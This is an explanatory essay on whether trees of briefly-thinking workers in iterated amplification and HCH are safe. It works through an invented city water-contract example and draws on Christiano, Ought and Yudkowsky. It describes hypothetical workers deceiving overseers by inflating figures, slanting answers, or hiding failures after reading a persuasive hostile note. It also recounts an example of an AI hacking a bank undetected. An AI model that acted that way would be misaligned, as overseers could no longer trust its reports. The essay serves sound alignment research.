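# The local-computation safety argument for trees of bounded workers

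## Trees of workers who each think briefly

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too large for any one person to answer or check. It is based on the idea of a tree of workers. One worker receives a hard question, splits it into smaller ones and hands these to other workers, who may split them again. Each worker thinks briefly about a small amount of text and returns one answer to the worker who asked, until the first worker can answer the original question. A worker may be a person or a model that stands in for one.

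According to the local-computation argument, such a tree is safe because each worker, with only a few minutes and a page of text, has too little time and information to carry out an elaborate deception or steer events towards a private end. Whether this makes the whole tree safe depends on what each worker does, what workers pass to one another, and how a trained model comes to replace a human worker.

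Training a model requires a signal that distinguishes good performance from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as tasks where no person can supply that signal, because no person can take in enough of the task to judge the result. Developers then tend to use something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A model optimized hard for that measure may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification would instead build the judgement of a large task from people's judgements of small pieces.

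### Humans consulting HCH

The idealized form of the tree comes from Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short post from January 2016 that he republished in 2018. In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best way he knew to define precisely a person's "enlightened judgment" on a question.

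In symbols, let H(Q, M) be the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he has machine M to consult. HCH is then a machine M for which

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

M stands on both sides, and this causes trouble. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged, any answer at all satisfies the equation and nobody in the tree does any work. A reader of the post raised a nastier possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever receives it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that when questions can go round without end the definition fits a whole class of machines, and that somebody would have to do separate work to rule out the bad ones. A tree with a bottom does not have this ambiguity. Let M₀(Q) be Hugh's answer with no help, and let Mₙ₊₁(Q) = H(Q, Mₙ). Each machine in the series now depends only on the one before it. (A brainwashing answer could still do damage in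 such a tree, but some worker would first have to write it or come across it.)

Christiano hoped that practical versions, with a learning algorithm in place of Hugh's copies, would be as capable as the algorithm allowed and would still reflect the person's judgement. He was unsure of both, and he saw a tension between them because a more guarded Hugh makes the system weaker but more likely to serve Hugh's interests.

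### The water contract, and one worker's turn

Suppose a city council must decide whether to sign a twenty-year contract with a company that would run its water-treatment plant. The contract is 300 pages long. The case is invented, but it resembles one that Christiano and colleagues sketch, the comparison of two designs for a public transit system, which they divide into usefulness, cost and risks and then divide further. A small tree for the contract might look like this:

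```
Should the city sign the contract?
├─ 1. What would the contract bind the city to do?
│   ├─ 2. What does clause 14 mean?
│   │   └─ 3. How does the contract define "change in circumstances"?
│   └─ 4. How could the city end the contract early?
├─ 5. What would the contract cost over twenty years?
│   ├─ 6. What do the yearly fees add up to?
│   └─ 7. What would it cost the city to run the plant itself?
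└─ 8. Can the company do what it promises?
    ├─ 9. Does the filter supplier have a record of failures?
    └─ 10. Would the treated water meet the legal limit for lead?
```

That makes ten sub-questions and eleven workers, counting the one at the top.

In a May 2018 talk, Ought, a non-profit that studied this kind of divided reasoning with human participants, described a single worker's turn. One example is the worker who gets question 2.

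1. The question arrives with the text of clause 14 attached, and a clock starts. Ought suggested a limit of about fifteen minutes.
2. The worker reads the clause and may write notes on a scratchpad. The clause lets the company raise its fees after a "change in circumstances", a phrase that the contract defines somewhere else.
3. The worker sends out question 3. A different worker answers it, under the same rules. In the idealized tree the first worker's clock stands still in the meantime.
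4. The answer comes back: any rise in energy prices of more than 5 per cent in a year.
5. The worker returns one answer, that the company may raise its fees whenever energy prices rise by more than 5 per cent in a year, and that clause 14 sets no upper limit. The turn is over, and the worker carries no memory of it into any other.

Each worker has a budget to divide among its sub-questions, which limits how large the tree can grow. A worker can also pass on a pointer, which is a reference to a document, without reading the document or copying it into the message. Without pointers, nobody could ask about a 300-page contract, because the whole contract would have to fit inside the question.

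Ought wanted short, isolated turns because of the record they leave. If a different person handles each question and nobody works for long, no one can build up a hidden train of thought over hours. Workers can contribute to each other's thinking only through written messages.

Each worker is therefore unaware of most of the problem. The worker on question 6 sees twenty amounts of money and may not know that they have to do with water. The worker on question 9 sees a supplier's name and a pointer to a register of incidents, but not the contract price or the answer about clause 14. The worker at the top knows what the council wants to decide and sees three short answers, with a pointer to a contract that no worker in the tree has read in full. Ought's project overview, *Factored Cognition*, says that such workers "don't know the big picture".

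Designs differ in how much a worker may read. Here a worker may read as much as fits into fifteen minutes. Stricter versions, meant to keep out harmful inputs, let a worker read only a few words at a time.

### The worker's time and the tree's time

Limiting each worker to fifteen minutes does not limit the total work a tree can do. Even the small tree above can use up to two and three-quarter hours. Ought asks its readers to imagine having fifteen minutes to answer a question, with up to 100 fast copies of themselves to delegate to, each of whom also has fifteen minutes. Together, the person and the copies can work for about 25 hours. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the total is over 2,500 hours. Another level brings it to about 250,000 hours, or nearly 29 years of continuous thought, although no participant has thought for more than fifteen minutes. The local-computation argument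 depends on that limit for each worker, while the scheme's usefulness comes from the large total.

People disagree about how far such totals can substitute for one person's long study. A reader asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could do if each person made ten queries and thought for one day, a total of more than a billion person-days. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could use pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Christiano made his guess in a comment thread without a derivation, and nobody has run a tree of that size with people.

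### Amplification and distillation

Using a billion workers for each question is infeasible, so iterated amplification trains a model to give the answers the tree would have given. The method alternates between two steps.

Amplification combines many calls to a weaker worker into a more capable system. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for a human H working with several copies of a model X. The human receives a question, asks X a series of sub-questions and then composes an answer. The human doesn't need to split the question cleverly or efficiently. The group only has to do somewhat better than X alone.

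Distillation trains a single, faster model to imitate the amplified system. In the 2018 paper, this model, called X, learns from the amplified system's answers to questions. X answers at random at first, so the human gets no help and can answer only easy questions. Once X has learned to answer those, it can help the human with slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. To save the human's time, a second model learns to imitate how the human splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

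Ajeya Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares the process with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The program's neural network suggests moves, a slow search uses the suggestions to find better moves (amplification), and the network is then retrained to predict what the search will choose (distillation). Go's rules determine who won, but the water contract has no such score, and the only standard for a good answer is how people divide the question and weigh the parts.

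This kind of training never runs the eleven-worker tree as drawn. Late in the process, one person might split the council's question into three, and X would answer each without sub-questions because earlier rounds had taught it what a worker with helpers would have said. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model's internal procedure will generally not mirror the tree. A safety argument may therefore be about the tree of brief workers or about a model that has learned to match its answers. Cotra accordingly lists two conditions. Amplification must not introduce "misaligned optimization" when it combines safe workers, and distillation must not introduce it when it trains the faster model.

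### Corrigible, optimization, deception

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) calls an agent corrigible if it helps the people it serves find out whether they built the right system and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control. This is much broader than the definition some writers use, in which an AI system is corrigible if it lets people switch it off. A worker in the tree is corrigible in Christiano's sense if it is honest and cooperative and leaves the person it serves able to notice and correct errors. The worker on clause 14 who reports that the definition was ambiguous, and quotes it, is behaving corrigibly even if the reading it prefers turns out to be wrong.

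Christiano preferred corrigibility to a perfect grasp of human values because he thought it would repair itself. An agent with only a rough idea of its user's wishes still knows that the user would want it to improve that idea, so small errors should shrink as agents help to build further agents. He wrote that it would be enough to show that each round of amplification preserves corrigibility. He presented this as an informal account of why he was optimistic, and he granted that learned corrigibility can fail as other learned behaviour can. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), a later look at the programme, describes one of its foundations similarly, as agents that would not lie to their supervisors because the supervisors would not want them to, and warns that this "sounds much simpler than it is".

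Optimization means searching possible answers or actions for the one that does best by some measure. Most optimization is harmless, as when a worker looks for the cheapest of three bids. Problematic optimization is search for outcomes that the people served would not want, as when a worker tries one wording after another to find the one most likely to make the council sign, whatever the terms. One worker may do such a search alone, or many workers may each do a small part of it.

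A worker deceives if it chooses an answer, or leaves something out, to make the reader believe something false. If the worker on clause 14 reports a cap on the fees because it misread the text, it has made a mistake, but if it reports a cap knowing there is none, it is deceiving, even though the council receives the same wrong sentence. Christiano thought it much easier to judge whether somebody is being misled than to devise a strategy for misleading them. If he is right, a worker with little time will find it easier to be honest, but he offered the comparison as an intuition and had not measured it.

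### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small computational tasks. One task was to find where a given item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated k times. To find its place after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it lands after 20, and then where an item starting from that place lands after another 20. The other tasks included finding the distance between two points in a network and working out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions. In each task X, the model being trained, had to answer questions about a large body of facts, and it learned from answers produced by splitting those questions into simpler ones.

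As hoped, X learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained directly on correct answers, using roughly twice the computation per question. Iterated amplification took 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while direct training took tens of millions of correct examples. This is decent evidence that the training loop can be stable, and that a model can learn a skill from demonstrations of how to break a problem down, without ever seeing correct answers from an outside source.

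But no person took part as a worker. A hand-written algorithm played the human's role because, as OpenAI's announcement *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explained, an actual human would have introduced complications. Christiano and colleagues say outright that the experiments don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also don't test the local-computation argument, because a hand-written algorithm can't be persuaded by what it reads, and the task of reporting where an item lands after 40 shuffles involves nobody to mislead and offers no gain from misleading.

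## Why a short task on a small input was expected to be safe

Christiano gave the core of the local-computation argument in 2018, in written replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had objected that a large group can carry out a plan that none of its members understands, so the members' good intentions may not constrain it. Christiano answered that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures inside a system, which a designer can try to keep out. He said he was not arguing that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He called a system aligned if it tries to do what the people it serves want. Under his plan, the designer starts with "weaker agents who aren't internally doing problematic optimization", combines them into a more capable group without introducing such optimization, and then repeats the process.

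Christiano reasons about problematic optimization roughly as a cook reasons about nuts. A dish contains no nuts if none of its ingredients contains nuts and nobody adds any in the kitchen. The same reasoning can't prove that a dish will taste good, even if every ingredient does. Cooking can also create substances that no ingredient contained, as frying potatoes creates acrylamide, which is why his plan has a separate condition on how the workers are put together.

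### The premises

Neither man set the argument out in full. Pieced together from the exchange and from Christiano's posts, it has five premises:

1. A system works against the people it serves only if some specific optimization pressure pushes it that way. Christiano states this in the exchange.
2. A worker with only minutes to think has too little time for problematic optimization of its own. This is a reconstruction. Christiano asks for workers that do no such optimization, but he doesn't tell Yudkowsky that short time is what prevents it.
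3. A small enough input cannot corrupt a worker. Christiano states this as a hope.
4. The workers mean well to begin with. Christiano states this as something he would expect of copies of himself.
5. Combining the workers adds no problematic optimization. Christiano states this as a condition that the design has to meet.

The conclusion is that the tree as a whole does not try to bring about outcomes that the people it serves would not want. Christiano states this as his goal, but the step from the premises to the conclusion is again a reconstruction. Problematic optimization has to be started by a worker, be set off by something a worker reads, or arise from the way the workers are combined. The premises are meant to rule out all three.

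An optimization pressure is anything that keeps favouring some results over others. Suppose the tree wrote a thousand summaries of the water contract and kept the one that readers found most convincing. The selection would favour convincing summaries, including misleading ones, even if no worker in the tree intended to deceive anyone. An argument that works by ruling out such pressures can fail if it overlooks one, and Christiano didn't claim to have a complete list. He told Yudkowsky that one difficulty with his approach was understanding better which forms of optimization cause trouble.

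The premise about time has the least support in the exchange. Yudkowsky recalled a practical reason for limiting each simulated person to a day: nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a month. Ought wanted short turns for the written record they leave. But a short turn might also make a worker safer. If the worker on clause 14 wanted to persuade the council to sign, he would have to guess what the council was deciding and which way his answer would push it, then find a wording that misled without looking odd beside the other workers' answers. He would have fifteen minutes to do this and deal with the clause itself, and he couldn't carry a half-finished plan into another turn.

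The time limit can't replace the assumption that workers mean well. A short turn makes elaborate deception harder, but a worker who wanted to do damage could still write a plain lie, such as "clause 14 caps the fees", in five seconds.

These premises concern the tree. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he also needed informed oversight and reliability for the trained model that replaces it. Informed oversight means that a stronger overseer can see enough of a model's reasoning to tell when an action has been optimized for a bad side effect. Reliability means having ways to find the situations in which a model is likely to behave badly, or to show that it won't. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

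### Trying and succeeding

The conclusion is about what the tree tries to do. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, from April 2018, Christiano calls an AI system aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". His example is an assistant who buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to get H what H wanted. An aligned assistant can also misunderstand an instruction, fail to see that an action has a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

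Christiano kept to this meaning. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the aim as building powerful assistants that "only try to help their operators". In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, he again defined alignment by what a system is trying to do. His stereotypical example of misalignment was an AI that wants a future full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

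Whether a failure is one of competence or intent does not depend on how much damage it causes. Suppose the worker on question 10 confuses milligrams with micrograms and reports that the treated water meets the legal limit for lead, when it contains a thousand times as much lead as the worker thinks. People could fall seriously ill, but the failure is still one of competence, because the worker was trying to give the right answer. If the worker had noticed the mistake and kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, that would have been a failure of intent, even if the mistake had been harmless.

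Some cases are harder to classify. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the programme, imagined an AI that is asked to make some money and hacks into a bank undetected, because it doesn't know that its user would think this wrong. Christiano counted this as a failure of competence that a reasonably able system would avoid. He would have judged it differently if the AI had avoided detection because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it.

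The distinction between honest mistakes and schemes matters because short turns and small inputs probably cause more mistakes. A worker who can't see the whole contract will sometimes misread a clause that the rest would have explained. Christiano accepted a similar drawback. He told Yudkowsky that the imperfect imitations he hoped to train would "mess up all over the place", and that the goal was to arrange things so that being much less clever would not break their alignment. An honest mistake is also easier to deal with than a scheme, because a worker who has added up the fees wrongly will let anyone check the sums.

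Even if every premise of the argument is true, a tree of well-meaning workers could still design a dangerous machine by accident. Commenting on a later summary of iterated amplification, Christiano wrote that the method wasn't really intended to avoid catastrophic mistakes, only intentional catastrophic actions. As with a well-intentioned human assistant, people would have to deal with mistakes separately, by making the system more competent or by not using it where a failure would be catastrophic.

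The argument also has a gap between its premises, which are about optimization, and its conclusion, which is about trying. The natural way to connect them is to say that if nothing in the tree searches for a harmful outcome, nothing in the tree is trying to cause one. That seems right for a tree of people. It is less clear what "trying" means for a trained model, which is partly why Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise". He warned against inferring a system's aims from its training objective. For example, evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans aim for fitness.

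### Workers who scheme and workers who are turned

The time limit is meant to keep a worker from scheming of its own accord, and the input limit is meant to keep something it reads from turning it against the people it serves.

Christiano sets out the case for small inputs in *Universality and Security Amplification*. He imagines a group of copies of himself. On one day in a million, a copy might by chance be struck by "an irresistible urge to watch the world burn." But an attack works every time, so a clever argument that convinces one copy to sabotage the group will convince ten copies who read it.

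His remedy is to break a large question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. Let k⁰ be the complexity of the simplest questions, those that the workers can't split any further, and let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one worker. The hope is that

k⁰ < kᴬ.

If so, the group can split a question of complexity kᴬ or more until every piece falls below kᴬ, so no worker ever has to look at an attack. An attack on the group would then have to be more complex than one that could compromise a single worker. Building groups out of groups should raise the required complexity further, until no attack is feasible. A short, strange message can count as more complex here than a longer, ordinary one.

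To make this work, Christiano says he would need a procedure for splitting questions and a suitable measure of complexity. He would then have to argue that every question above k⁰ splits into strictly simpler pieces, and that every question below it is safe. He would also have to argue that the group is corrigible whenever all its members are, which depends on how the workers are combined and has little to do with what any of them reads.

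A worker can keep to its time limit even when the input limit fails. Suppose the worker on question 9, who is checking the filter supplier's record, opens the register of incidents and finds a long note in which the supplier argues persuasively that reporting the failures would cause a panic and cost lives. The worker reads it in two minutes and reports a clean record. The worker had no time to devise a deception, but the supplier had spent months on the note. The time limit doesn't restrict whoever wrote the text, and it may even make things worse by leaving the worker less time to find the flaw in a bad argument.

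A small input can also be unsafe if the worker has a long time to think. For example, a worker might be given only the question "Would the treated water meet the legal limit for lead?" and a year to think about it. The input contains no hostile text, but in a year the worker could work out what sort of organization asks such a question and what that organization would do with each answer, and could form a plan of its own.

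The limits on time and input overlap a little, since a person can read only so much in fifteen minutes. A worker who sees only a few words, as in the stricter designs, also knows less about whom to deceive and why. Neither limit prevents the one-in-a-million urge, but both restrict how far a worker could act on it in a single turn.

### Good answers to a bad question

Christiano calls it an open question whether the group will be corrigible even if every worker is honest and nothing corrupts any of them. One of his examples needs only two innocent-looking questions. A worker asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?"

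In the water case, a worker might answer the first question by saying that the council wants the lowest cost to residents. A second worker, asked how best to achieve that, might sincerely answer that the city should sign quickly and schedule the public hearing for afterwards. Both workers answered what they were asked, but the second treated a rough guess at the council's wishes as the whole of them and searched for whatever scored best by that guess.

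In a later discussion, Christiano suggested rewording the question so that the worker asks what to do *given* that this is the best available guess about what the user wants. A worker answering that question has a reason to check the guess with the council, and should notice that a late hearing takes part of the decision away from the council. He thought the workers could probably keep this attitude through a whole tree of questions, but he wasn't sure.

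Christiano wrote that the person in the tree has to do something other than "being sensible", and must understand which kinds of optimization cause trouble to avoid them. He had also agreed with Yudkowsky that aligned workers can together carry out unaligned optimization, and that "we're back to square one" if they do. He attributed his dispute with Yudkowsky to different views on how far difficult thinking can be divided into pieces, and hoped to settle it by testing simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed.

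### Three pictures of a worker

In 2019, AI safety researcher William Saunders described three ways of imagining a worker in HCH. Each gives a different reason for trusting the tree.

In one picture, the worker is Bob, a person hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. He takes his turn as the workers on the water contract do. The reasons to trust him are that he means well, thinks in human concepts, and writes to the other workers in ordinary language that somebody could monitor. The local-computation argument most naturally brings this picture to mind.

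In another, Bob is replaced by a team of safety researchers led by Alice, who write down 100 million questions that, they claim, capture all human reasoning. For each question, they write the sub-questions to ask and a little code to combine the answers. (At ten minutes a question, this would take more than 8,000 years of full-time work.) Each worker is then an entry in a lookup table, which can't scheme because it doesn't think. Trust in the system depends on what Alice's team knows about AI safety, any proofs they have about the system, and how well it performs in demonstrations.

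In the last picture, Bob returns with a manual that Alice's team has written for splitting questions corrigibly. The team has tested the instructions on people like Bob and now monitors the quality of his work. Bob takes the place of a table too large to write out. Saunders compares him to a translator. Nobody could list the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but a person can learn to translate any of them.

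Saunders thought the Mechanical Turk picture was incomplete. He found it hard to trust that such a tree could keep growing without control passing, deliberately or by accident, to an unsafe computational process. Bob can be decent and still not know that "What behavior is best according to those values?" is dangerous to ask. Alice's team might have realized this and put a warning in the manual.

The tree's safety also depends on Alice's team writing the table correctly. The local-computation argument doesn't apply to the team, because its members can think for years, discuss the whole design and try it out. A short time limit and a small input may protect the tree while it runs, but they don't correct mistakes the team made in the table.

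Wei Dai pointed out that using the lookup table and the manual also loses part of the appeal of learning from human reasoning, which was that it might cope with problems nobody had foreseen. Alice's team would instead have to find and solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance. Saunders replied that a person with a manual can still spot a typo and answer sensibly, and that the team could add misspelt questions and a thousand sanity checks to the table. But he granted that a worker who sees very little of the input can notice and correct only a limited range of mistakes.

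## How much a worker can do in minutes, hours or a day

Proposals for these trees differ on how long a worker's turn lasts. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), gives a worker "between 15 minutes and a day". Ought suggested 15 minutes. Yudkowsky recalled Christiano describing people who live for one day, and in a forerunner of HCH Christiano had imagined spending "a few days" on each question. A few days is about a hundred times as long as Ought's 15 minutes, even counting only working hours.

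In the 2018 experiments, an algorithm supplied the demonstrations used for training. If people had to supply 24,000 of them, fifteen-minute turns would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Day-long turns would take that person nearly a century, and month-long turns 2,000 years. Real tasks might need more demonstrations than the simple tasks in those experiments did.

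Safety plays little part in this reasoning. A reader of one of Ought's write-ups vaguely remembered that workers were short-lived so that powerful AIs would be switched off before they could develop in unfriendly directions. Another reader replied that the reason was that short samples of human behaviour are easier to collect. The limits in these proposals are not based on how long a deception takes. A limit chosen to suit a training budget may still happen to make workers safer.

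### What a deception takes

Suppose the worker on question 7, who must estimate what it would cost the city to run the water plant itself, wants the council to sign the contract and considers giving a figure that is too high. To do this well, she has to notice that a false figure would help, work out who will read it, and choose one they will accept. Nobody seems to have timed people doing this, so the time estimates here are guesses.

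She notices the chance in seconds, because a high cost for the city obviously makes the company look cheap. The worker on question 6 might not notice a chance in a whole day, but that is because he sees only twenty unexplained amounts of money. A time limit therefore does almost nothing to stop workers from noticing a chance.

The time limit does more to stop the worker from working out who will read her answer. In fifteen minutes, she can guess that somebody will compare her figure with the company's fees. In a day, she could estimate those fees and consider which other workers might be pricing staff or chemicals and whether anyone is likely to ask her question twice. A fifteen-minute limit probably rules out most of this detailed work, and a one-day limit very little of it, though the crude guess may be all she needs.

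The time she needs to find a convincing figure depends on how closely it is checked. If nobody checks it, she can add 20 per cent to an honest estimate in under a minute. If the reader wants a breakdown, she has to invent wages, energy bills and repair costs that add up and agree with public records, which could take hours. She also has to make a rough honest estimate before she knows what a plausible lie looks like, which uses some of her fifteen minutes. A short turn therefore helps most against lies that have to survive a detailed check, and only if somebody carries out the check.

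All of this assumes that she begins planning when the clock starts. A worker who decided years ago that cities should never run water plants has already done his planning. Whenever a question touches on public ownership, he slants the answer against it, which takes him seconds. In HCH every copy of him would follow the same rule, so the copies could all push the council in the same direction without discussing it. A trained model could also follow such a rule, and it might do far more in one fast step than a person does in a minute.

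Some alignment researchers want such workers to be myopic, meaning that they consider only the question at hand and ignore the long-term consequences of the answer. A short turn doesn't ensure that either, since a saboteur can spend all fifteen minutes thinking about the council's vote. Nor does a long turn rule out myopia, because a conscientious clerk can spend a month thinking only about clause 14.

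### Inventing what no worker has time to learn

The tree must also be able to do difficult work when each worker's turn is short, and Yudkowsky doubted that it could. He asked Christiano to imagine bright workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, live for one day each, and can only just understand algebra by the end of it. He then asked how a system of such workers could invent Hessian-free optimization.

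Hessian-free optimization trains neural networks by using the curvature of the error (how quickly its slope changes) to choose each adjustment, without writing out the Hessian, the enormous table of second derivatives that fully describes the curvature. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody used the method any more. He picked it because he wanted an idea with no everyday metaphor. One can explain a second derivative to a beginner as acceleration, but he saw no similar shortcut that would let somebody without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design.

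He could see one way for the tree to succeed. The workers might carry out, symbol by symbol, the instructions of a program that understood the mathematics even though they didn't. Each worker would then be like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine" (a simple model of a computer that can run any program). But workers who lived for only one day would have too little time to understand whether the program was using the method for good or harm.

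Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince him otherwise was to run the experiment. He meant an experiment on something simpler than Hessian-free optimization, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He saw their dispute as one about how far thinking can be divided, so he wanted to know which simpler tasks Yudkowsky expected to fail. He thought people could do things that looked even harder to him. He accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like, but expected that even humans with little time each would eventually arrive at good enough answers.

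In another discussion, he said calculus didn't worry him because people can write it down formally, and workers can divide up anything that can be written down. Each worker might keep track of a different condition that a theory must satisfy. On this account, intuition is a faster way to reach conclusions that the formal steps would also reach. A flash of insight is harder to divide up, but the tree can instead generate a great many candidate solutions and check each one.

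Christiano recognized that both substitutes create a safety problem. Workers who follow formal rules may not be able to tell whether a theory is only making predictions or is also searching for some harmful outcome. And a search through many candidates is a powerful optimization, which might turn up one that fools the workers who check it. Short turns can therefore push the tree towards the large searches that the local-computation argument is supposed to keep out. Christiano answered that workers can divide the checking too. A theory that works against its users has to contain reasoning about how to do so, and he hoped that workers could find this reasoning piece by piece.

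One critic thought that important scientific problems require too much context for short-lived workers. He imagined a scientist who spends a week digesting all the work so far and then vanishes, and a replacement who spends another week doing the same. Christiano asked for specific examples of knowledge that many short-lived people couldn't hold between them. He agreed that it was an open question whether distributing knowledge this way works.

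### Is HCH like one person thinking for a long time?

Supporters of HCH often describe it as a substitute for one person thinking for a very long time. One supporter gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. There may be hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and dozens of things to check in each neighbourhood. A person with enough time could check them all, and so could many copies of that person, with one copy looking at safety in one neighbourhood, another at prices, and others combining the reports and comparing neighbourhoods in pairs.

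House-hunting divides well because house prices in one city have little bearing on crime in another. The water contract is harder to divide, because whether the fees are reasonable depends on how easily the city can leave, which depends on who would own the pipes afterwards. A lawyer who reads all 300 pages can notice such connections without planning to look for them, but a tree of workers finds them only if someone asks the right question. A researcher with experience of engineering teams made a similar point about people. He thought ten colleagues could design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and came to share much of the same understanding. He argued that the project would collapse if they were replaced with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

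A critic who called HCH an "infinite bureaucracy" objected to comparing it to one person thinking for a long time, since nobody in the tree thinks for long. Another researcher, who had used the comparison, said it didn't have to be literally true. The hope was that a large team of non-experts could together be as capable as an expert, and the comparison was meant to help people see why. Christiano agreed that one could think of HCH this way "if all goes well", but added that nobody knew whether it would. He also found it unclear what it would mean for a human to think for 10,000 years. He noted that people tend to assume a long-lived human would stay aligned, and that they can't assume the same of HCH.

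The local-computation argument gains little from a close resemblance between a tree of workers and one person with 10,000 years to think. That person could plan a very elaborate deception. If the tree could do everything the person could do, it could presumably work out such a plan in pieces, and short turns wouldn't rule this out. The tree's safety would then depend on whether other workers could recognize the pieces in the written messages.

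### Long enough to help, too short to scheme

The length of a turn has to satisfy two demands. Let c be the time a worker needs to catch up with the question and its context, w the time for the smallest useful step after that, and d the time to plan a dangerous deception. The turn, T, is useful and safe if

c + w ≤ T < c + d.

Such a T exists only if w is smaller than d, meaning that a worker who has caught up can do something useful faster than he can plan something dangerous. For a plain lie that nobody checks, d is perhaps a minute, and hardly any useful step is that short. Elaborate deceptions take longer to plan, so they leave a wider range of possible values for T. But d may also shrink as a worker catches up, because knowing what the council has to decide helps him both to read a clause properly and to misreport it.

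People disagree about c as well. One participant in the debate about HCH guessed that scientists given a week each might spend a day or two learning what others had found and still make progress. With a week, the worker on question 7 would have plenty of time to invent her wages and repair bills.

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a trial of relay programming with ten-minute turns. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 experiments, had suggested the idea. He expected less than a twofold slowdown on some work, such as building the visible parts of an app. A researcher who commented before anyone had tried it predicted a slowdown of more than fiftyfold on a hard mathematics problem that might take one person five hours, which would mean over 1,500 ten-minute turns.

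The trial used problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. Each player worked for ten minutes, writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor, and then handed both to somebody who hadn't seen them before. The relay ended when a player found the right answer. The 103 volunteer programmers worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four of the 40 problems they started.

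The result is only weak evidence against ten-minute turns, because the trial had no proper comparison with people working alone. Ought estimated that one player would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The relays spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, and 15 of the 40 had five people or fewer, so many stopped too early to reach a solution even if relay was only modestly slower than working alone. Ought concluded only that relay with inexperienced players was probably less efficient at problems of this kind.

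One player found that some documents had grown to ten pages with no clear next step, and that reading them sometimes took the whole turn. He made the most progress when somebody had left a small job that he could do without understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. With a job like that, c is almost zero, and the worker also learns little that would help him deceive anyone. But another player, who also has only ten minutes, has to understand the problem well enough to describe the job.

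Players in the relay worked in a chain rather than a tree, and they could see the original problem and everything earlier players had left. Ought moved on to tree-shaped experiments in 2019 and noted that the relay would matter less if the tree structure turned out to be important. A failed relay is therefore weak evidence against trees. It provides no evidence about how long deception takes, because the volunteers were all trying to solve the problem.

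The longest relay does suggest that short turns can make work less safe. Its 41 players worked for nearly seven hours in total and made substantial progress, but a mistake in one line of code was still there when the last player finished. Ought thought the players had struggled to find it because the problem was so large and each of them had only ten minutes. They would presumably have had the same trouble finding a deliberate mistake.

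## How small an input must be to rule out attacks

How small a worker's input has to be depends on how short an attack can be, which nobody knows. Christiano's guesses suggest a limit of a few words or perhaps a sentence, far less than the page the workers on the water contract have been reading.

### High and low bandwidth

Saunders named two designs that people had often discussed as if they were one. He called the worker an "overseer" because the worker supervises the model that learns to imitate it. A high-bandwidth overseer may read as much of the input as fits into the turn, as well as the answers to any sub-questions. Beyond that, the design mainly needs this person to be trying to help. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only items from a finite set, and this restriction covers both the question and every answer that comes back. Anything outside the set stays behind a pointer.

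The worker on clause 14 has so far been a high-bandwidth overseer. Under the stricter design, he couldn't read the clause. He would see something like "What does [a] mean?", where [a] points to the clause. He would then ask other workers to divide [a] in two, say what each half means, and combine the two meanings. Christiano calls this meta-execution and sketched much the same procedure for a single sentence. Even the fourteen-word reply the worker received earlier, "any rise in energy prices of more than 5 per cent in a year", might be too long for him.

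Christiano didn't start with this design. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), one participant recalled describing the worker to Christiano in March 2016 as a simulated person who had one day to think and had to write down anything worth keeping. The participant said that Christiano didn't object at the time and came up with security amplification in October 2016.

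He moved to small inputs because high-bandwidth workers seemed too easy to attack. An outsider can hide an attack in the documents that a worker reads, and a corrupted worker can pass it on to others. A bigger tree also has more workers who might go wrong by chance and start the trouble themselves. Saunders took Christiano to believe that a tree of high-bandwidth overseers would probably become misaligned after some number of rounds of amplification. (Christiano hadn't given up on them entirely. He thought it might be possible to make the trained model safe by other means even if the human workers remained open to attack.)

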